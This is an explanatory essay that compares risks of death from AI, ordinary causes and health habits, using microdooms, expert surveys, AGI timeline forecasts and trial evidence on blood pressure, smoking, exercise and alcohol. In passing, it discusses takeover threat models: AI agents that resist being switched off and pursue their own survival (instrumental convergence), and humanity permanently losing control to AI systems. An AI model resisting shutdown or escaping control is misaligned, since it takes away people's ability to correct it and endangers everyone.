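# How individuals should weigh AI safety work against their own health and other ways of helping people

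## The choice and the units used to compare its options

AI safety work is paid or unpaid research, policy or support work meant to lower the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. It includes research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. Many people in the field, and some of those who build the most advanced systems, believe that AI could kill everyone. Anyone who shares that belief has to decide how to divide their time and money between reducing a danger to their own life and everyone else's, looking after their own health, and helping strangers in ways with a longer track record, such as preventing malaria.

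Suppose a woman in her twenties has ten free hours a week and $5,000 a year to spare. She could spend the hours volunteering for a group that studies AI policy, exercising, or helping at a food bank. She could spend the money on an AI safety organisation, on medical tests and a better mattress, or on mosquito nets. She can combine most of these options, since three hours of running leave seven for something else, and fastening a seat belt takes almost no time from any of them. She therefore needs to know what the next hour or dollar would achieve in each use, not whether AI safety "matters more" than her health. The answer changes as she does more of one thing, since the first hour of exercise in a week does more for her heart than the fifteenth. A career is harder to split because hardly anyone holds two full-time jobs, but she can still divide what a job achieves by the hours it takes.

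### Micromorts, microdooms and money

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of dying. An operation that kills one patient in 10,000 exposes each patient to 100 micromorts.

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the unit to estimate what safety careers achieve. A research programme that cuts the chance of existential catastrophe from 10% to 9.99% averts 100 microdooms.

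Suppose that the catastrophe kills everyone. Then one microdoom is one micromort for each of the roughly 8 billion people alive, and

8,000,000,000 people × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

The 8,000 expected deaths are an average over possible outcomes in which either everybody dies or nobody does. This is an upper limit, because some existential catastrophes would leave people alive. For example, humanity might permanently lose control of its future to AI systems and go on living under them. If existential catastrophes killed half of all people on average, a microdoom would equal half a micromort per person, or 4,000 expected deaths.

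The value of a statistical life turns small risks into money. It is the sum implied by what people pay to avoid small risks of death, and US policy puts it at about $10 million. If a million people each pay $10 to get rid of one micromort, they have together paid $10 million and, on average, prevented one death. So a micromort is worth about $10. To the woman with the spare hours, if she counts only herself, averting one microdoom is worth the same $10. To 330 million Americans it is worth $3.3 billion, and to the whole world $80 billion. (That last figure values every life at the American rate. People in poorer countries pay much less to avoid the same risk, so the $80 billion reflects a moral decision to treat lives equally, and nobody has measured a willingness to pay it.)

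The gap between $10 and $80 billion is why self-interested and altruistic reasons should be kept apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of some health measure removes one micromort from a person's own risk of death, while an hour of safety work averts a ten-thousandth of a microdoom. The health measure then reduces her own risk 10,000 times as much as the safety work does. But if she counts everyone equally, the hour of safety work prevents 0.8 expected deaths, compared with a millionth of a death for the hour spent on health. Even if she values a stranger's life at only a thousandth of her own, the hour of safety work is worth about 800 micromorts to her, compared with one for the health measure.

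These comparisons depend on marginal effects, meaning what one more person, hour or dollar changes rather than what the whole effort achieves. A thousand researchers might together avert 10,000 microdooms, an average of ten each, while one more researcher would avert only two because the others have already taken the most promising projects. Someone deciding whether to join should use the figure of two rather than the average.

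A lower risk of extinction is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they contributed. Averting one microdoom takes a micromort off each of 8 billion people, nearly all of whom contributed nothing. Free riding means enjoying such a good without helping to provide it. If 1,000 people each give a dollar to a project that produces $2 of benefit per dollar, spread evenly among them, each ends up a dollar better off. But each person gets back only a fifth of a cent from their own dollar, so anyone who keeps theirs while the other 999 give ends up even better off.

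The totals also depend on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, so a microdoom means the loss of at most 8,000 expected lives. Someone who also counts possible future people, and thinks 800 billion of them would otherwise live, has to add another 800,000.

### How likely people think an AI catastrophe is

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it asked them for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question,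 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median had doubled from 5% a year earlier, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Individual answers also varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who answered this question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%.

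How reliable these figures are depends mostly on who replied. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. Nobody knows whether the 90% who didn't reply worry less. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. The wording of the questions seems to be a smaller problem. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, three of four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes produced a median of 5% in 2023, and the fourth produced 10%.

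Asking a chatbot does not provide an independent estimate. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the explanations, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have already published.

Professional forecasters give some of the lowest estimates. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, though their accuracy may not carry over to predictions about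 the end of the century. Because the institute chose participants who disagreed, the gap of more than 150 to one shows how far apart informed people can be, not how common each view is.

In a newer exercise by the same institute, a panel estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The 10% equals the median in the AI Impacts survey, but the two figures measure different things. The newer one covers disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity without being existential catastrophes, and it leaves out a loss of human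 control in which nobody dies, which would be an existential catastrophe. For a person thinking about her own survival, the question about deaths is arguably the better one. A 10% chance of an event that kills at least a tenth of people means at least a 1% chance of death for the average person, or 10,000 micromorts.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individuals' estimates of the risk from AI, which range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yoshua Bengio's estimate is 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives 10–25%. More estimates appeared in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us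 all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

These estimates are opinions, and nobody who holds them claims to have measured anything. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it.

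### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Irving named no time horizon, while Williams's estimate covered the next three years and assumed that governments do not regulate AI and nobody coordinates a slowdown. Someone who accepted Williams's estimate, but saw an even chance of regulation or a slowdown that would cut the risk to 10%, would put the overall risk at 40%. Any estimate with a deadline also depends on when advanced AI is expected to arrive.

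Selection accounts for more of the difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered nearly the same question that AI Impacts put to researchers in 2023. The audience's mean before the event started was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an event about extinction are not a random sample, and neither are people who choose AI safety as a career.

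But much of the disagreement is real, and it is about what advanced AI will be like. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two groups. Some see AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, while others expect something more like an agent that resists control. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 when rating, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The optimists quoted in the Los Angeles Times add that AI would still need humans to build and run things in the physical world, and that people usually fix a problem before it becomes a disaster.

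Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about safety research. About 63% of the whole sample had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as their own survival. Field takes this as a sign that better explanation would help. It may, but it is just as possible that people who already worry learn the vocabulary as a result. The survey cannot show which came first, because it included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

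Arithmetic can also change the answer a lot. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an older contest essay, used a survey of 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in AI risk. They gave probabilities for each step on the way to a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Their answers average between 19% and 39%, depending on the method and on whether only the self-described experts are counted, but the essay's headline figure is 1.6%.

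The essay is right that a typical case can be much safer than the average suggests. Suppose that catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and that the chance of each is either 90% or 10%, with no way to tell which. Each then has a 50% chance on average, and the two together 25%. But the four possible combinations are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, so in three cases out of four the true risk is 9% or less. For a decision about expected deaths, however, the average matters. Someone who cannot tell which of the four cases she is in faces a 25% chance of catastrophe, and the 81% case accounts for most of that. The conversion from microdooms to lives should therefore not use the 1.6% figure.

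The evidence doesn't show which risk estimate the woman with ten free hours should use. Her choice limits how much she can expect safety work to achieve. At the sceptics' 0.12%, everyone in the field together can avert at most 1,200 microdooms, while at the worried experts' 20% the limit is 200,000. If safety work removes the same share of the risk either way, switching from the higher estimate to the lower one divides its value by about 170. That is a large difference, but it is much smaller than the factor of 8 billion between counting only herself and counting everyone.

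### Two questions

Many people who aren't researchers also worry about AI. In a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults in mid-September 2026, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one. Politico ran the poll amid a burst of alarming headlines, so it may overstate settled opinion. Still, the three groups total 63%, which is well over 150 million American adults, and only a tiny fraction of that number work on AI safety or give money to it. Among researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more or much more safety research.

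The choice is how one person should use her next hour and her next dollar. A related question is why people together do so little about a danger that so many of them say they see. They may be free riding, each leaving the work and expense to others. They may be mistaken about the size of the risk, or about whether anything can reduce it. Present spending may also be about right, because the danger is small or because more money would achieve little.

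## A young person's risk of dying from AI and from everything else

In 2022 a 23-year-old British man posted a calculation under a pseudonym on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. He works on AI safety, and it annoyed him that people treated it as a concern only for those who care about distant future generations. So he compared his own chances of dying from AI and from anything else over the next 30 years. He estimated 3.7% for AI and 5.3% for everything else, which made AI 41% of his risk of dying before age 53.

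### How he got 41%

He took the probability of AGI arriving in each year from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He used 7.9% as the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives, a figure from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He took the risk of dying from other causes from British life tables, which show what share of people die at each age.

He then added up the risk for every year to 2052. Dividing his 3.7% by 7.9% shows that he was working with a chance of about 47% that AGI arrives by then:

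47% × 7.9% = 3.7%

3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3) = 41%

He called AI his most likely reason to die young, although it makes up less than half of that risk (41%). The other 59% is spread across all diseases, accidents and suicide, and no single one of these accounts for more than a quarter of ordinary deaths. His chance of dying young from the largest of them would therefore be at most about 1.3%, compared with 3.7% from AI.

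He thought these inputs could be too high or too low. Hardly anyone outside his own community had seriously estimated when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, so the published numbers probably came from people already worried about it. But his own guesses were even higher, at a 25% chance of catastrophe given AGI and a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. Those two guesses alone imply a 12.5% risk of catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2040, more than twice his risk of dying from all other causes up to 2052.

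As a reader pointed out, the sum also counts some deaths from AI in futures where he has already died of something else. Correcting this error hardly changes the result, because only about one man in 20 dies of other causes in those 30 years.

### What the 41% leaves out

Carlsmith's 7.9% is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which people might survive. Nobody knows what fraction of catastrophes would kill everyone, but if it were half, the man's risk of dying from AI would fall to 1.85% and AI's share of his total risk to 26%. But Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate of the risk by 2070 after he first shared the report, and that increase would roughly cancel out the halving.

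Another reader pointed out that AI is not the only possible catastrophe. He assumed a 0.39% chance each year of a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia, and a 50% chance that a given British person would die in it. Over 30 years that gives a risk of death of about 5.7%, which is more than the risk from all ordinary causes together. Adding it to the total cuts AI's share to 25%. Other estimates of the nuclear risk are much lower, but the author accepted the point and added a caveat to his post. He was used to comparing risks of extinction, where he thought AI dominated, but a person's own risk of dying also includes events that fall short of extinction, such as a war that kills half the population.

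The longest argument was about error bars. One reader thought it misleading to put the AI figure, a guess about something that has never happened, beside life tables, which come from counting deaths. If the AI figure could be ten times too high or ten times too low, AI's share could be anywhere from 6% to 87%. The author replied that predicting from life tables also involves guesswork, because it assumes that death rates will stay the same for 30 years, with no great war, worse pandemic or medical breakthrough. He also doubted that a range around a probability means much, since a probability already expresses uncertainty.

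For someone deciding what to do, the author is mostly right, because the average risk is again what counts. If she thought 0.37%, 3.7% and 37% equally likely, the average would be nearly 14%. But the objection does weaken his claim that AI is his most likely single cause of death. That would probably be false at 0.37%, so the ranking depends on a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

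The most serious problem is the condition "if I die young". Even on the author's own figures, he has a 91% chance of reaching 53. As one critic observed, people who die young mostly die of the things that kill young people, so a comparison limited to early deaths will make bus accidents look more important than Alzheimer's disease, though that is no reason to worry more about buses. The critic added that the 30-year window would make sense only for someone who placed no value on his life after 2052. The author conceded much of this in his post, noting that over a long enough period the chance of dying from something else approaches 100%, while the chance of dying from AI never exceeds 7.9%.

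He reasonably replied, though, that an early death takes away more years. Someone who avoids Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, while a young man who avoids a bus probably has 60 years left. The author hadn't worked out what this does to his life expectancy, but it can be roughly estimated. Suppose that the catastrophe, if it comes, kills him at 38, halfway through the period. A British man of that age can expect about 42 more years, according to the Office for National Statistics' *National Life Tables, United Kingdom*, which use deaths from 2021 to 2023. A 3.7% chance of losing 42 years is an average loss of about a year and a half, out of the 56 that a man of 23 can expect. All other deaths before 53 take away about 1.9 years on average. AI's share of the years he can expect to lose to death before 53 is therefore about the same as its 41% share of the deaths, although a loss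 of a year and a half sounds much less alarming.

One reader of the post worried more about suicide and risky behaviour among the young people he had met in the effective altruism community than about their dying in a global catastrophe. The author shared this concern, which had been his biggest hesitation about posting. He told anyone who felt dread that 3.7% "just isn't that high".

### A simulation of a whole lifetime

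A year later another pseudonymous author, born in 2001 and living in the US, avoided the 30-year window by simulating entire lives. In each simulated life, the person faces the ordinary American death rate for men every year until AGI arrives. The arrival date comes from a distribution with a median of 2034, based on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. AGI may then kill the person. If it doesn't, there is an 80% chance that someone will eventually use it to stop people dying of old age, after an average wait of five years. Ordinary death rates apply during the wait.

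Many runs of this simulation gave the author's own life five possible endings:

- death before AGI: 10%
- death from AGI: 35%
- survival of AGI, then death because nobody ever solves aging: 11%
- survival of AGI, then death while waiting for the solution: 1%
- survival until the solution arrives: 43%

For anyone born after about 1970, death from AGI and living to see aging solved were the two most likely endings.

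The 35% estimate is almost ten times the previous year's 3.7%, mainly because the author assumed a much more dangerous AGI. The person lives to see AGI in 90% of the simulated lives, and AGI kills them in 39% of those (35 ÷ 90). The British man used 7.9%, which he borrowed from Carlsmith. The author described the newer assumptions as relatively pessimistic and the curve behind them as very rough.

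To show how much depended on this, the author ran the simulation again with more "conventional" assumptions. These tripled the waiting time for AGI, which moved the median arrival to 2056. They also set the chance that AGI kills everyone at 15% if it arrived in 2023, falling steadily to 1% if it arrived in 2060. The risk of dying from AGI fell to between 1% and 4% for most people, and the most likely outcomes were dying before AGI and living to see aging solved. Most of the drop comes from combining the two changes, because a later AGI is also much safer under these assumptions. If it arrives in 2056, the chance that it kills everyone is only about 1.3%.

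The simulation accounts properly for dying young, since it follows each person until they die or no longer have to die of old age, and it counts each death only once. But its hopeful outcomes have little support. The author chose the 80% "without much thinking about it", and the split between 11% and 43% follows almost directly from that choice. One critic called the five-year wait "extremely wild", because decades of research have barely slowed aging in parts of the body and testing a treatment takes years while the subjects age. Another thought the people in charge of AGI might well not want to abolish death.

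A third objection concerned the author's assumption that, before AGI, medical progress would save about as many lives as wars and engineered pandemics would take, leaving death rates unchanged. The critic didn't see why two unrelated processes should cancel out. The author answered that the model had to stay simple, and that longer lives would mostly reduce the 10% who die before AGI. This seems fair, as removing that outcome altogether would change the other figures by only about a tenth.

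The author also used the five endings to compare a person's options, including trying to delay or hasten AGI. Whether either is worthwhile depends largely on how much the person would value a very long life.

### When forecasters expect AGI

Both calculations need a date for AGI, and the forecasts have moved a lot since 2023. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes detailed AI forecasts, responded with much shorter timelines. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely on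 it for all its research than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress much.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had hardly moved, but Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher has since gone from about 2030 to 2027. That change came mainly from one report about one company, so it could reverse, especially as METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. However, all three of the group's updates in 2026 moved towards earlier dates. The first, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

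Even people who take fast progress seriously disagree about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam is more sceptical, and argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the fast forecasts rely on benchmarks of tidy tasks with clear right answers. Internal data from OpenAI and Google, he argues, show that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of the messier work people do there. He also finds that the gap between forecast and practice is widening. He uses little data from Anthropic, which hadn't released similar figures, so it is unclear whether the company METR studied is moving faster than the others.

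Most heads of AI companies expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away. He admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention, so his dates are not purely forecasts.

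Larger panels of experts give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May, before the METR report. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the same forecasts give a 25% chance that it will be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much as human labour.

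In the AI Impacts survey of published researchers, the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Portfolio reports that the researchers gave even odds by 2042 to machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when asked when every occupation could be automated, they answered 2098. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same thing, and the survey's organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap between the answers. The answers also predate nearly two years of progress.

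Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

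Older predictions fit this pattern. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 20.5%, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel implied about 40% by 2047, although the two questions defined AGI differently. But 18 months is a short test, and accuracy about the next model doesn't guarantee accuracy about the 2040s. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that every group of experts has shortened its estimates and that none seems especially reliable.

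### The 2022 sum with 2026 figures

A man who is 23 in late 2026 will be 53 in late 2056. In the 2021–2023 British life table, 99,085 of every 100,000 males born reach 23 and 93,953 reach 53, so 5.2% of 23-year-olds die within 30 years. That may be slightly too high for the future because the table covers part of the pandemic.

The slow forecast is based on the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert. A straight line between that expert's figures for 2050 and 2065 gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2056 if it comes this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives 48%. The fast forecast assumes AGI is certain by 2056. This is slightly more confident than anyone's stated view, but few people who expect AGI in 2027 or 2028 would put much probability on the second half of the century. Both rows keep Carlsmith's 7.9%. The last column assumes, purely as an example, that half of existential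 catastrophes kill everyone and the rest kill nobody.

| Forecast | AGI within 30 years | Death from AI | Death from other causes | AI's share | AI's share if half of catastrophes kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 post | 47% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 41% | 26% |
| 2026, slow | 48% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 42% | 27% |
| 2026, fast | 100% | 7.9% | 5.2% | 60% | 43% |

The slow forecast for 2026 gives almost the same result as the one from 2022. The fast forecast roughly doubles the risk from AI, and no forecast could raise it more than that, because the chance of AGI was already near 50% and can't go above 100%. For a woman of the same age, AI's share of the total risk of dying is larger (56% in the slow case and 72% in the fast one), because the danger from AI is the same but only 3.0% of women die of other causes between 23 and 53.

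Changing the 7.9% matters far more than changing the date. The sceptical forecasters' 0.12% would make AI about 2% of the man's risk, while the worried experts' 20% would make it 79%. The 2022 post kept the 7.9% constant, but its author expected the true figure to be higher if AGI comes soon, because researchers would have less time to solve alignment. If he is right, the fast row is too low.

The new figures also show that a shorter period inflates AI's share. If the slow calculation stops in 2039, when the man is 36, AI accounts for 61% of his risk of dying, compared with 42% over the full 30 years, because very few men die of anything else before 36. His risk of dying from AI by then is only 1.6%. The 1.6% or the 3.8% is a better guide to how worried to be than the shares, which are more useful in arguments about what young people die of.

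Even 3.8% is a large risk. It equals 38,000 micromorts, while everything else exposes the man to about 580 in his first year. But one person can't necessarily reduce a large risk by much. Suppose his whole career in AI safety averted ten microdooms (an invented figure) and that every existential catastrophe would kill everyone. His own risk would drop from 38,000 micromorts to 37,990. The 2022 post says that its numbers probably don't justify working on AI safety for purely selfish reasons, and that the same is true of climate change, because one person's effect is tiny.

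## Health measures for someone who expects advanced AI within twenty years

Someone who can do almost nothing about her risk of dying from AI can still lower her risk of dying before AGI arrives. A LessWrong post gives advice on this to people who expect AGI in less than 20 years. Its author thinks living until AGI is very worthwhile, partly because AGI might bring far better medicine. The post ranks common hazards by how many micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) they add.

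### The ranking of hazards

Hard drugs come first, followed by mountaineering, dangerous sports, motorcycles and long car journeys. Most of the figures hold up fairly well against public statistics:

| Hazard | The post's figure, in micromorts | Public statistics, in micromorts |
|---|---|---|
| Daily heroin use | 20,000 a year | about 21,000 a year |
| Climbing Everest | tens of thousands per ascent | nearly 40,000 per successful ascent |
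| Paragliding | 74 per launch | 74 per launch |
| Skydiving | 8 per jump | 8 per jump |
| Motorcycling | 1 per 6 miles | 1 per 8.8 miles |
| Driving | 1 per 250 miles | 1 per 370 miles |

The road figures in the last column are for Britain in 2024, and the paragliding figure comes from 18 deaths in 242,355 flights in Turkey. The heroin figure comes from Degenhardt and colleagues' 2011 review of 58 studies of people who used opioids regularly. It counts deaths from every cause, including some that would have happened anyway. The Everest figure is too high for a single attempt, because many climbers turn back before the summit.

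Other entries are less reliable. The post gives 13 micromorts for taking MDMA, but its author admits not knowing where the number came from. It seems to include people who also take other drugs, since the estimate for a tablet of MDMA alone is about 0.5. The post gives 200 micromorts for a typical mountaineering trip, but the risk varies widely. On the Matterhorn, 213 people died in about 75,000 ascents between 1981 and 2011, which is 2,840 micromorts per ascent. The post also recommends flying rather than driving on long trips, and puts the risk of flying at one micromort per 1,000 miles. That figure dates from 1979, and airlines have become much safer since.

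For seat belts, the author assumes that someone drives 250 miles in an average week, at a risk of one micromort. Going without a belt roughly doubles the risk, adding another micromort a week, or about 50 a year. The US road-safety agency estimates that a belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45%, so going without one multiplies the risk by about 1.8. At British death rates, the added risk would be about 35 micromorts a year. At $10 per micromort, the belt is worth $350 to $500 a year to the person wearing it, and it takes a few seconds per trip. *Singularity Survival Guide*, a similar list on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls road accidents the daily threat that most people underestimate.

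The ranking leaves out suicide, which killed about 38,000 Americans in 2010, an average of 120 micromorts per person. That is more than twice the risk from not wearing a seat belt. In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026), John-Clark Levin, who researches the path to advanced AI, attributes about 58% of the risk of death for Americans aged 15 to 44 to accidents, suicide and homicide. For many young people, looking after their mental health probably matters more than giving up skiing, which carries a risk of less than one micromort a day.

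### Why the post divides slow harms by five

Smoking and drinking mostly kill people decades later. The post starts from figures published by Ronald Howard, the decision analyst who introduced the micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death). In those figures, smoking 1.4 cigarettes or drinking half a litre of wine adds one micromort. If AGI arrives in ten years and medicine then removes all remaining damage, only ten of roughly 50 years of risk count, so the post divides the risk by about five. One micromort then corresponds to about seven cigarettes or 2.5 litres of wine.

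Howard's figure for smoking looks too low. At his rate, someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day for 50 years (365,000 in total) has a 26% chance of dying from smoking. Long-running studies of smokers suggest the true chance is about 50%.

A bigger problem is that dividing by five assumes the harm is spread evenly over the years. After the division, the estimate for smoking 20 cigarettes a day is still about 1,000 micromorts a year, but a British man of 23 faces only about 580 a year from all causes. His near-term risk from smoking must be much smaller than the post suggests. But for a 60-year-old who has smoked since his teens, much of the extra risk from past smoking falls within the next 20 years, so he should hardly divide it at all.

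### The evidence on exercise, smoking, blood pressure and alcohol

Most research on healthy habits is observational: it compares people who chose different habits. People who exercise also tend to smoke less, earn more and be healthier to begin with. Researchers adjust for the differences they have measured, but others remain, and this confounding can make a habit look more protective than it is. Randomised trials avoid the problem by using chance to decide who gets a treatment.

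The best trial evidence is for lowering blood pressure. SPRINT, a 2015 US trial, recruited 9,361 people aged 50 or over with raised blood pressure and a high risk of heart disease. Doctors aimed for a systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) below 120 in one group and below 140 in the other. After just over three years, 3.3% of the first group had died, compared with 4.5% of the second. The difference is about 12,000 micromorts, equal to the benefit of wearing a seat belt for 240 years by the LessWrong post's estimate. The lower target also caused more fainting and kidney injury. SPRINT probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the organisers stopped it early when the results looked good, but ESPRIT, a 2024 Chinese trial of 11,255 people, tested similar targets and found about a fifth fewer deaths with the lower one. Neither trial provides much evidence about healthy 25-year-olds.

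Nobody can randomly assign people to smoke for 30 years, so the main evidence on smoking is observational. *Smoking Cessation and Short- and Longer-Term Mortality* (Cho et al., 2024) used data on 1.48 million adults in four countries. Smokers died at nearly three times the rate of people who had never smoked. Among people in their fifties, those who had quit less than three years earlier had less than half the excess risk of those who still smoked. Confounding is unlikely to explain a difference that large, and a trial also suggests that quitting lowers mortality. The Lung Health Study offered a quitting programme to some of 5,887 middle-aged smokers and left the others to their usual care. About 22% of those offered the programme quit for good, compared with 5% of the others. Over 14.5 years, the death rate was 15% lower in the group offered the programme, even though most of that group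 kept smoking.

Observational studies and trials disagree about how much exercise lowers the risk of death. *Leisure Time Physical Activity and Mortality* (Arem et al., 2015) pooled observational data on 661,137 people and found that those who did one to two times the recommended minimum died at a 31% lower rate than those who did none. But in Generation 100, a Norwegian trial of 1,567 people in their seventies, five years of supervised exercise made no clear difference, and between 4% and 5% died with or without it. The trial may have missed a real benefit, since few people died and the comparison group also exercised a lot. Results published in 2025 from CHALLENGE, a trial of 889 people who had finished treatment for colon cancer, were more encouraging. After eight years, 90% of those offered a three-year exercise programme were alive, compared with 83% of the rest. Exercise probably lengthens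 life, but the reduction in risk could be much smaller than 31% for a healthy young adult.

No large trial has tested whether moderate drinking changes death rates. The US National Institutes of Health cancelled one in 2018 after finding that its staff had sought money for it from the alcohol industry. Older observational studies often found that light drinkers outlived people who didn't drink, but many of the non-drinkers had quit because they were ill. *Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality* (Zhao et al., 2023) combined 107 studies covering 4.8 million people and tried to correct for this. It found no significant benefit from light drinking, and higher death rates among women who drank at least 25 grams of alcohol a day (about a third of a bottle of wine) and men who drank at least 45. Heavy drinkers therefore have good reason to cut down, while the effect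 of an occasional glass is too small or too uncertain to matter much here.

### How short timelines change the value of health

*Are healthy choices effective for improving live expectancy anymore?*, a question on LessWrong, suggests that healthy choices might hardly matter. An aligned AGI could presumably repair the damage from bad habits, and an unaligned one would kill healthy and unhealthy people alike. Healthy habits would lengthen life only if neither AGI nor a cure for aging arrived. An older reader replied that he was more likely to die of bodily failure before about 2050 than to be killed by AI, so a healthy lifestyle still made sense for him. It would also make him feel better in the meantime.

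*Prudential implications of the most important century* starts from much the same expectations but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that if people will soon be able to live indefinitely, each extra year of life is immensely valuable because it raises the chance of surviving until then.

An example shows that each argument suits a different person. Suppose AGI arrives in exactly 20 years, and everyone still alive then has a 50% chance of a much longer healthy life and a 50% chance of dying immediately. (This is close to the result of the lifetime simulation described earlier, in which 48% of the people who reached AGI lived to see aging solved.) A 25-year-old man has about a 2% chance of dying within those 20 years, while a 60-year-old man has about a one in three chance.

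Each of two men can wear a seat belt for the next 20 years or take up a lifelong habit that cuts his risk of dying from disease by a tenth. In an ordinary future, the habit adds about a year to either man's life. Adult death rates double with roughly every eight years of age, so someone whose risk is a tenth lower is about as likely to die in a given year as someone a year younger.

The younger man's habit does little for him in the first 20 years, since disease causes less than half of deaths at his age:

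2% × 42% × 1/10 = about 0.08%, or 800 micromorts

Nearly all of the older man's risk comes from disease. The habit raises his chance of reaching 80 by about 2.7 percentage points (27,000 micromorts). This is somewhat less than a tenth of his one-in-three risk, because some of the men it saves would die of something else before 80.

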